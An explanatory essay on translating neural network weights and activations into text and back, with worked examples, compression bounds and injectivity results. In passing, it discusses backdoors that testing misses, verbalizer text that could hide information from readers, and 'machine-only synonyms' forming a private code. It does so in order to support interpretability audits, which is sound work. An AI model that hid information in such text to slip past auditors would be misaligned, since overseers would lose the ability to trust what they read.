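# Whether a neural network's weights and internal states can be translated into readable text and back

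## What a translation into text and back has to preserve

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights. Programmers write the architecture, which sets how the weights combine with an input and with one another. A training procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well on examples or earns reward. Large language models have billions of weights. They also compute activations, the intermediate results of processing an input, which change from one input to the next.

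A person reading either list can tell almost nothing about what the network has learned or what it will do. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* finds versions of this old complaint in the epilogue to the 1988 edition of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* and in the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI. Translation is one possible remedy. One program turns the numbers into text, and a second program, which sees only the text, turns it back into numbers. If the recovered numbers match the originals, the text left nothing out. How useful this is depends on what exactly has to match and what counts as readable.

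### A network with nine weights

Both points are easier to see on a network small enough to write out. This one has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units that sit between input and output, and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1\cdot x_1 - 1\cdot x_2 + 0)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1\cdot x_1 + 1\cdot x_2 + 0)$$

$$y = 1\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2 + 0$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The weights are the nine constants 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The three zeros are biases, which a unit adds regardless of its input, and they count as weights too. Training would produce less tidy values, perhaps 1.0004 instead of 1, but round numbers keep the arithmetic short.

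For inputs of 3 and 1, the first hidden unit computes 3 − 1 = 2. The second computes 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The hidden activations are (2, 0), and the output is 2. Inputs of 1 and 3 give hidden activations of (0, 2) and the same output. The network computes the distance between its two inputs, $|x_1 - x_2|$.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, write the general form of such a network as

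$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j) + c,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $c$ is the output bias. The hidden units together make up one layer, and larger networks stack many layers.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token its own list of numbers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles on the insides of language models, describes each layer as reading from this list, called the residual stream, and adding its result to it. If the tiny network above worked this way, its hidden layer would add (2, 0) to the inputs (3, 1) and pass on (5, 1) instead of (2, 0). Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's, while the other layers process each list roughly as the tiny network processes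 its two inputs. When researchers talk about translating "an activation" of a language model, they usually mean the residual stream at one layer and one token.

### The round trip

Call the thing to be translated the internal state $s$. It can be a set of weights or an activation. A verbalizer $E$ is any map from an internal state to text, and a reconstructor $D$ is any map from text back to an internal state. Doing one after the other is a round trip, and it is lossless if

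$$D(E(s)) = s$$

for every state in the range of interest. The reconstructor may know the architecture in advance, but everything it learns about this particular state has to come from the text.

Suppose a verbalizer describes the hidden activations (2, 0) as "the first unit is active and the second is silent". It would describe (6, 0) in the same words, and no reconstructor can return both from one text. A lossless round trip therefore requires the verbalizer to be injective, meaning that it never gives two different activations the same description. A verbalizer could meet this requirement by stating each unit's exact value, as in "the first unit is at 2 and the second is at 0".

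A network can also lose information before any translation starts. In the tiny network, the inputs (3, 1) and (5, 3) both produce hidden activations of (2, 0), so even a perfect description of those activations can't show which input produced them.

When a round trip is only approximate, researchers need a score for how close it comes. A common one is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared distance from the state to its reconstruction}}{\text{mean squared distance from the state to the average state}}$$

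The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. Suppose there are four hidden activations, (2, 0), (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 6), and a verbalizer reports only which unit is active. The reconstructor's best guesses are (4, 0) and (0, 4), each of which misses by a squared distance of 4. The average state is (2, 2), and the mean squared distance to it is 12, so the FVE is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. The text scores this well even though it omits what the network computes, the distance between the inputs, so a reader can't tell whether they were 2 or 6 apart. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 for language-model activations translated into English prose and back. The example doesn't show that this prose loses anything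 comparable, but the score alone can't rule it out.

### Same numbers, same function, same behaviour

A translation may not need to return exactly the same weights, because different weights can compute the same function. Doubling the first hidden unit's incoming weights to 2 and −2 and halving its outgoing weight to 0.5 changes three of the nine weights but leaves the output the same for every input. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups weight settings into classes whose members all compute the same function. Two networks in the same class are functionally equivalent.

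A looser standard asks only for the same behaviour on some chosen set of inputs. Here is a lookalike with quite different weights:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| Inputs | Original | Rescaled copy | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 |

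Anyone who tested the lookalike only on zeros and ones would pass it as a perfect copy.

These three standards come from work on stealing models. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) asked how well an attacker could copy a network by only sending it inputs and seeing its outputs. They distinguish an exact copy of the architecture and weights, a functionally equivalent copy, and a high-fidelity copy, which agrees with the original on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. They dismiss the exact copy as a strawman, because a network's weights can be rescaled without changing its outputs, so outputs alone can't identify the original weights. A verbalizer has access to the weights, so exact recovery is a fair standard for it.

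Each standard implies the looser ones, except that identical weights guarantee identical outputs only if the machine also does the arithmetic in the same way. Computers round when they add, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, $(10^{30} - 10^{30}) + 1$ comes out as 1, but $10^{30} + (-10^{30} + 1)$ comes out as 0.

Some of these standards are much easier to check than others. Comparing two lists of weights is trivial, and so is running two networks on a thousand test inputs. But Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding functional equivalence from the two sets of weights is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, a claim that a translation preserved a network's function often rests on a finite set of inputs, so its strength depends largely on which inputs were chosen.

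The choice is similar for activations. If a reconstructor returns (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), the activation no longer records which input was larger, but someone who checked only the tiny network's output would miss the change because the output is still 2.

### Three meanings of "readable"

The simplest verbalizer prints the weights. For the tiny network it produces "1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0", and a reconstructor given the architecture puts each number back in its place. This round trip is lossless for a network of any size if the weights are printed with enough digits. Software commonly stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, and nine significant decimal digits always identify such a number uniquely. Eight digits are not always enough, because there are 393,216 different 32-bit numbers between 1000 and 1024 but only 240,000 decimals with eight digits, so some different numbers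 would be printed identically.

Printing weights with fewer digits makes the translation approximate, though often only slightly. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, printed the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 each, to three decimal places and rebuilt the classifiers from the text. Accuracy on test images changed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and for one classifier it went from 82.36% to 82.37%. This is good evidence that the text preserved nearly everything the classifiers needed for their task, but it doesn't show that they behaved identically. A rebuilt network could correct some of the original's mistakes and make an equal number of new ones, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore distinguish accuracy from fidelity, which requires a copy to repeat the original's mistakes.

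For networks with one hidden layer there is a firmer guarantee. Cha and colleagues printed small networks, each of which stores a picture, to six significant digits, and bounded the damage that rounding can do anywhere on the picture:

$$\max_x |f(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\le\; |c - \hat c| + \sum_j \left(|v_j - \hat v_j|\,M_j + |\hat v_j|\,\delta_j\right)$$

Hats mark the printed values, $M_j$ is the largest activation that hidden unit $j$ can reach, and $\delta_j$ is the total change in its incoming weights and bias. If the first weight of the tiny network were 1.0004 and were printed as 1.000, the bound would be 0.0004 for inputs between −1 and 1. The printing is no longer injective, since 1.0002 would also print as 1.000, but the function barely changes.

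So a lossless translation into text exists, and the program for it takes only a few minutes to write. But the printout is readable only in the sense that it consists of printable characters.

A stricter sense requires grammatical sentences, but these can still be useless to a reader. "The first hidden unit multiplies the first input by one and the second input by minus one" is good English, yet a description of eight billion weights in such sentences would be as useless to a person as the numbers. Sentences can even allow the state to be recovered exactly when their meaning has nothing to do with it. If a verbalizer and a reconstructor share the convention that "the king crossed the river" stands for (2, 0), then $D(E(s)) = s$ holds for that state, but the reader learns nothing about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training objective does not itself require the text to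 be readable or its meaning to bear on the activation.

In the sense that matters most, a text is readable if a person can use it to work out what the network will do on an input they haven't tried. "The output is the distance between the two inputs" is readable in this sense, because a person given 10 and 4 can easily work out that the output is 6. A reconstructor could also use that sentence to build a network that computes the same function, but it couldn't recover the exact weights, such as whether the original's first weight was 1 or 2. "The output is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and otherwise 0" is just as clear, but it is correct for inputs of zeros and ones and wrong for inputs of 2 and 0.

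### The open question and why it matters

A translation exists, but whether a learned one can be both faithful and understandable is still open. "Faithful" can mean that translating back recovers the exact state, or only that it preserves the function. The tiny network is encouraging because its one-sentence description leaves out only details that don't affect the output, but it was hand-picked. Nobody knows whether a trained network with billions of weights has a complete description that a person could follow, and much of what such a network does may well have no short summary.

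The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program whose source code is missing. On that analogy, printing the weights gives only the machine instructions. Researchers want the source code, and a compiler that turns it back into a program that does the same thing as the original.

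The practical motive for translation is oversight. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes working out what models are thinking as "a task of overriding importance". Testing a model reveals only what it does on the inputs tested, so it can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, even though the backdoor is in the weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) starts from the fact that weights and architecture together determine a network's behaviour on every possible input, and asks why researchers don't simply train a model to map weights to interpretations. One obstacle Atkinson names is the shortage of correct answers to train on, since researchers need the translator to find properties they don't already know.

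The main attraction of the round trip is that the result can be checked against the original numbers, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions in advance. But this check doesn't test whether the text describes the numbers correctly, so the text about the king crossing the river would get a perfect score.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Counting arguments give a minimum length for a lossless text, and theorems establish when inputs and functions can be recovered in principle. When a network is built from a known program, researchers can check the text directly against that program. Experiments on trained networks and trained translators measure how much survives translation in practice, including on contexts and networks unlike those in the translator's training data. Developers have also begun to use translated activations when they audit models before release.

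## How much text a lossless description needs

A lossless round trip needs a different text for every state, and $n$ bits of text can distinguish at most $2^n$ states. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more states than texts, at least two states must share a text, however good the verbalizer and the reconstructor are.

Take Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its activation at one layer and one token is a list of 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 57,344 bits of storage. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a description of 150 tokens, a longish paragraph, carries at most

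$$150 \times \log_2 152{,}000 \approx 150 \times 17.2 \approx 2{,}580 \text{ bits}.$$

That is 4.5% of the storage. A verbalizer would need about 3,330 tokens, or several pages, to give every possible list of 3,584 numbers its own text.

Most of those pages would be gibberish, because the calculation lets any token follow any other. Ordinary English is far more predictable. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. He used their results to estimate that an ideal code needs an average of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter of English, a quantity called the entropy. If a token averages four and a half characters, 150 tokens of ordinary English carry only about 400 to 880 bits.

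### The prompt as a description

An activation can hold far fewer bits of information than it takes up in storage. Once the weights and the order of the arithmetic are fixed, the prompt determines the activation, so a model can't produce more distinct activations at a given layer and position than there are possible prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 20-token prompt carries at most 344 bits, so every activation computed from it also carries at most 344 bits.

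The prompt that produced an activation, put in quotation marks, is a short lossless description of it. A reconstructor with its own copy of the model can run the model on the quoted prompt and read off the activation. The reconstructor that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained is well suited to doing something similar, because it has the target model's architecture, cut off at the layer whose activations it has to reproduce.

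There are more possible prompts of 3,332 tokens than possible 16-bit activations, so some different prompts must produce exactly the same activation. Those prompts could all be nonsense, though, so this doesn't rule out recovering the prompts that people actually write.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered whether their verbalizer would just copy out its input. They point out that it can't copy all of it, because its texts are under 500 tokens and the activations come from longer contexts. But the length limit alone doesn't rule out a compressed copy. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen's, 500 freely chosen tokens can hold about 8,600 bits, enough in principle for 1,500 to 3,200 tokens of ordinary English. The compressed text would look like gibberish, and their training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from its initial style, so this may never happen in practice.

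A quoted prompt is also a poor explanation. Someone auditing a model usually has the prompt already and wants to know how the model interpreted it, for example whether it represented the user as a child or the conversation as a possible test. The prompt determines the answer, but the auditor would have to do billions of multiplications to find it.

### Short recipes for large networks

A text can also describe weights losslessly by giving the recipe for them, which consists of the training code, the training data and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" choices). Together these determine the trained weights, again provided that the machine does the arithmetic in the same order.

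Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of a shortest recipe precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A different choice of computer or programming language changes the result by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. Processing a string adds little to its complexity. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,

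$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

so the output of a program $f$ is never much more complex than the input and the program together. If $f$ is a language model and $x$ is a prompt, this is the argument about quotation again.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. It plays better than any person, and its weights form a large file. Yet the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are so short that a few pages of code would describe the weights exactly. Someone who read that code still wouldn't know why the network chooses one move over another.

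In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suspect that there is no compact account of how a trained network recognizes images. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Researchers understand and teach those lines, but nobody they know can explain how the trained network, with its millions of weights, recognizes a cat. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and most of what a person knows about balloons (rubber or foil, often held by clowns) doesn't follow from any general principle. A network that has learned many such facts has to store them. This is a good reason to doubt that a short text could replace a trained network, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could describe some part of what the network does.

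The trouble with a recipe is that a reader has to run it. Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition by limiting the reader's computing time. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the seed reproduce it, but an observer who lacks the seed and has limited time can do no better than to copy it out. For an observer who can run programs for at most time $T$, they look for the program $P$ that minimizes

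$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data $X$ using the program. The length of the best program, called "epiplexity", is meant to measure the structure that this observer can find. Whatever the program can't predict counts as random to this observer. A person reading a description has very little computing time, so the training recipe for AlphaZero, though short, isn't useful to them.

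It is probably impossible to prove that a given model has no short exact description. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues cite, shows that any given formal system has a limit above which nobody can prove within it that a specific string has higher complexity. They say this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, far smaller than the weights of a language model. A counting argument shows that nearly all long strings of bits lack a short description, but it doesn't settle the question for trained weights, because they are not a typical string.

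The obvious way to describe a language model's weights exactly is to give the recipe for training them, but that recipe is long because it includes the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose 8 billion weights occupy about 32 gigabytes and whose training text occupies about 7 terabytes, which makes the recipe more than 200 times as long as the weights.

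Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to avoid most of this cost. A student model repeatedly generates candidate training samples, using a random-number generator with a known seed. A teacher model that has learned from real data picks one of the candidates, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher picked. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and the list of picks can repeat the training and end up with exactly the same student, without access to the teacher or the real data. If $P$ is the student's distribution over samples and $Q$ is the teacher's, a pick costs roughly

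$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

bits, which is zero when the two agree. For language models whose size and training data are balanced to make the best use of the available computing power, the total came to about one bit per weight.

This rate is remarkable, but the code reproduces the student, which only approximates the teacher, so it isn't a lossless description of a network already trained in the usual way. Producing the code can also be prohibitively slow, and the researchers calculated its length without generating it. A person reading the code would see a long list of numbers that look random.

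### What weights cost as text

Printing the weights avoids all this, and the printout's length is easy to measure. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used the token counter for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to measure printouts of a small game-playing network with 13,586 weights. At three decimals, the printout took 62,900 tokens, or 4.63 per weight. Using two decimals saved only 300 tokens. Writing each weight as a whole number of thousandths, so that 0.125 becomes 125, cut the total to 35,800 tokens, or 2.63 per weight, with no further loss of precision.

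Describing the weights in text is manageable for a network of that size but not for a language model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights but, as iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* points out, can take in only 131,072 tokens at once. Even written in thousandths, its weights would come to 21 billion tokens, enough to fill its context window 160,000 times. A person reading one weight per second without a break would take about 250 years. The same notes discuss feeding in 4,096 weights in place of each token, which would fit 6.7% of the model into the window, but the input would no longer be text.

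Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the digits. The sign and the digits hardly compress at all, so most of the savings come from the exponent. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values occur, and that an exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information on average instead of eight. By giving common exponents shorter codes, they stored models in about 11 bits per weight without changing a single bit of the output. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the limit for this kind of compression at about 10.6 bits per weight.

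Many of the bits in a network's weights don't seem to record anything the network learned. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them, and the improvement measures the stored information in bits. As the researchers added more sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits held no additional data.

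Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight by training models on invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Tan, Du and Feng repeated the random-token experiment and got 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a small model. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight. Shorter training lowered the measured values by 14% to 34%, so differences in training length may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and got a much lower figure of 0.78 bits per weight.

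The following table applies these rates to a model with 8 billion weights. The last three rows assume a code that uses all 17 bits a token can carry, so the text would not be English.

| Description | Size per weight | Tokens for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Printed to three decimals | 4.63 tokens | 37 billion |
| Printed in thousandths | 2.63 tokens | 21 billion |
| Lossless compression of 16-bit weights | 10.6 bits | 5 billion |
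| Information a model can memorize | 3.6 bits | 1.7 billion |
| Code for repeating a student's training | about 1 bit | 0.5 billion |

Only the lossless compression returns the exact weights of an existing 16-bit model. The memorization figure is a capacity measured on random data, and a text containing only this information could at best let someone build a different network with the same knowledge. Even the smallest total would fill about 3,500 novel-length books, and several times as many if written in ordinary English. A complete account of a large language model would therefore be too long for anyone to read, unless the model turns out to be far more compressible than anyone has shown. Most of that account would probably be facts about the world, which an auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't need.

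### The price of an approximate description

If readable descriptions have to leave things out, it helps to know how much accuracy a given length can buy. Rate-distortion theory, another of Shannon's inventions, gives the smallest number of bits that allows a given average error. The simplest case is a list of independent numbers that all follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance. If $D$ is the fraction of the variance that the reconstruction misses, each number costs at least

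$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{D} \text{ bits}.$$

An FVE of 0.7 means that $D = 0.3$, so a description takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.3) \approx 0.87$ bits per dimension. The 3,584 dimensions of a Qwen2.5-7B activation therefore take about 3,110 bits, which is a small fraction of the 57,344 bits used to store them but still more than 150 tokens can carry. At this accuracy, 150 tokens could cover about 2,970 dimensions if the verbalizer could use any tokens, and only 460 to 1,010 if it had to write ordinary English.

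The formula also works in reverse. If the verbalizer spreads its bits evenly over all the dimensions, the best possible scores are as follows.

| Text | Bits | Highest possible FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens of ordinary English | 400–880 | 0.14–0.29 |
| 150 tokens, freely chosen | 2,580 | 0.63 |
| 500 tokens of ordinary English | 1,350–2,930 | 0.41–0.68 |
| 500 tokens, freely chosen | 8,600 | 0.96 |

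The table rests on assumptions that real activations almost certainly violate. If those assumptions held, the FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 that researchers have reported for English descriptions of under 500 tokens would be suspiciously high. They are near or above the top of the table's range for ordinary English, which would suggest that the text carries hidden information. The comparison is rough because the reported scores come from models of other sizes.

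For a given set of variances, independent Gaussian numbers take the most bits to describe. Any correlation or other pattern among the dimensions can only reduce the number of bits, and activations have plenty of structure, since a prompt determines every one of them. The 0.87 bits are therefore an upper limit on what an ideal code would need for real activations with equal variances. A trained verbalizer will be less efficient than the ideal code assumed here.

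Unequal variances make the biggest difference. Here the cheapest strategy is to spend bits only on dimensions that vary a lot. With variance $\lambda_i$ in dimension $i$, the cost becomes

$$R_i = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold chosen to give the desired total error. Dimensions that vary less than the threshold get no bits, and the reconstructor just fills in their averages.

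Suppose, for illustration, that 358 of the 3,584 dimensions account for 80% of the variance. For an FVE of 0.7, the verbalizer can lose 30% of the total variance. It can lose 20% by leaving out the other 3,226 dimensions and another 10% from the 358. That 10% is one eighth of the variance in the 358 dimensions, so each of them takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 8 = 1.5$ bits. The whole description then takes 537 bits instead of 3,110 and might just fit in a paragraph of ordinary English.

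So a high FVE from a short text doesn't prove that the text contains a hidden code. But the text in this example leaves out nine tenths of the dimensions, and some of them may be important. FVE weights each dimension by how much it varies, so a dimension that rarely varies could matter a great deal and still barely affect the score. For example, a signal that appears only when a backdoor's trigger is present would have almost no effect on FVE.

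### When words are the problem

Some things are hard to put into words even when they take very few bits. Naming a day of the week takes less than three bits. But Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, reports that language models represent weekdays and months as points on circles and use these circles for addition. In an idealized version, weekday number $k$ has the coordinates

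$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

and moving three days ahead means turning three sevenths of the way around. Two days after Saturday therefore comes out as Monday without any special rule for the end of the week.

A verbalizer that receives the activation for Saturday might write "the text mentions Saturday". That is true, and a reconstructor that has learned the circle could use it to find the right point, but a reader learns nothing about the circle or about how the model adds days. Part of the problem is that the verbalizer receives only one activation at a time. English can state that "the weekdays lie at equal steps around a circle", but that sentence describes how seven activations relate to one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't currently show the geometry of representations or the algorithms that a model carries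 out.

In other cases the vocabulary may be missing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose coining new words for concepts that only one side has. They mention move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. Nobody has yet worked out what general idea, if any, lay behind it. They mostly grant that a long enough description in ordinary English would do, but reply that people who had no word for "house" would have to repeat its definition every time and could never arrive at "houseboat". The reply is reasonable, though a new word only saves effort after somebody has learned what it means, and the bits in the long description still have to be stored in a dictionary.

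Their method adds one new token to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Most of their experiments taught a model human concepts, such as the length of an answer. One instead trained a word on the answers that Google's model Gemma had scored highest and lowest, so that the word would stand for "good" as Gemma judges it. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 out of 5 on average, modestly higher than the 3.2 for "extremely not" good. People still had to guess the word's meaning from examples, such as an effusive tiramisu recipe for "good" and a refusal to give a recipe for "not good".

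In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained new words for seven simple traits, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers, and had Gemma explain each word in English. To test the round trip, they replaced the word in the prompt with its explanation and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. On average, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target, and the longer explanations moved it 83%. Some explanations failed, such as the one for a word that made the model overuse "like", which moved it only 32%.

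A word can at least partly pass a behavioural test and still mislead a person who takes it in its ordinary sense. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", and asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". Nobody had trained the models to develop a private code, so one may arise without round-trip training.

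Researchers have since used new words mainly to control models' behavior. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) tests them as a substitute for retraining a model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a new token to stand for an unwanted trait, puts it in the prompt during further training, and removes it before deployment, with the aim of removing the trait too. Neither use requires people to learn a concept they didn't already have. The most convincing case of people doing so is from 2023, when Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters using example positions rather than new words.

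## What can be proved about recovering inputs and functions

A prompt exactly describes the activation it produces, but a verbalizer that receives only the activation has to recover the prompt, which is possible only if no other prompt produces the same activation. Weights pose a different problem, because many settings of them compute the same function. Researchers have proved a good deal about both problems, though some of the proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

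### Different prompts, different activations

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in such models different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. With probability one,

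$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The probability is over the random weights that training starts from. The theorem assumes that these weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around any point. Polynomials, exponentials and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) qualify, but ReLU doesn't because it has a corner at zero.

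The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their activations,

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

For two different prompts, the difference between the network's internal states at the last position is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts therefore rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, a network that passes on only that token and its position separates them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give the same state for at least one pair still form a set of measure zero, and randomly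 drawn weights fall outside that set with probability one.

A gradient-descent step in training can't move a region of weights that has volume into one of these zero-volume sets. Each step is a real-analytic map, and except on a set of measure zero it stretches or bends small regions without flattening them.

The tiny network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ shows why ReLU is a problem. Its inputs (3, 1) and (5, 3) produce the same hidden activations. Before ReLU, a hidden unit with incoming weights $a$ and $b$ and no bias computes $3a + b$ for the first input and $5a + 3b$ for the second. These are equal only if $a + b = 0$, which is true of the weights 1 and −1 but would not be true of random weights. ReLU can also cause a collision by turning both numbers into zero when both are negative. This happens throughout a wedge-shaped region of possible weights, and random weights can easily fall in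 that region. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past such a unit, so using ReLU there wouldn't necessarily cause a collision.

The theorem also assumes that prompts consist of tokens. Transformers are not invertible if their inputs can be arbitrary numbers, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains.

### What rounding does to the guarantee

The theorem treats weights as real numbers with unlimited digits, but a computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights. A finite set has measure zero, so strictly speaking the theorem guarantees nothing about any model that exists. It also sets no minimum distance between activations. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer but notes that the argument about training doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates,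 both of which are common.

Whether prompts collide in real models must therefore be tested by experiment. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Nikolaou and colleagues report running 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through several models and comparing about 5 billion pairs of last-token activations. No pair came within $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations and found no collisions among 343 billion pairs per model.

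This is strong evidence for ordinary text. But the prompts most likely to collide are long and repetitive, and a random sample of articles and code contains few of them. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a string of ones with the same string plus one more 1. They proved that, if information about position fades with distance, the two last-token activations get arbitrarily close as the string grows. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, because a distance can stay above zero in exact arithmetic and still be too small for the computer to represent.

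Rounding can also produce exact collisions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a running total of ones stops growing at 256. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, use this effect to construct pairs of inputs that differ in one token but give identical outputs at all the other positions. The inputs consist of one token repeated many times and then another. They need at least $9 \times 2^p$ tokens, where $p$ is the number of binary digits the format stores after the point. That is 1,152 tokens for bfloat16 and 72 for one 8-bit format. The proof covers transformers that let every token attend to every other and have no information about position, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

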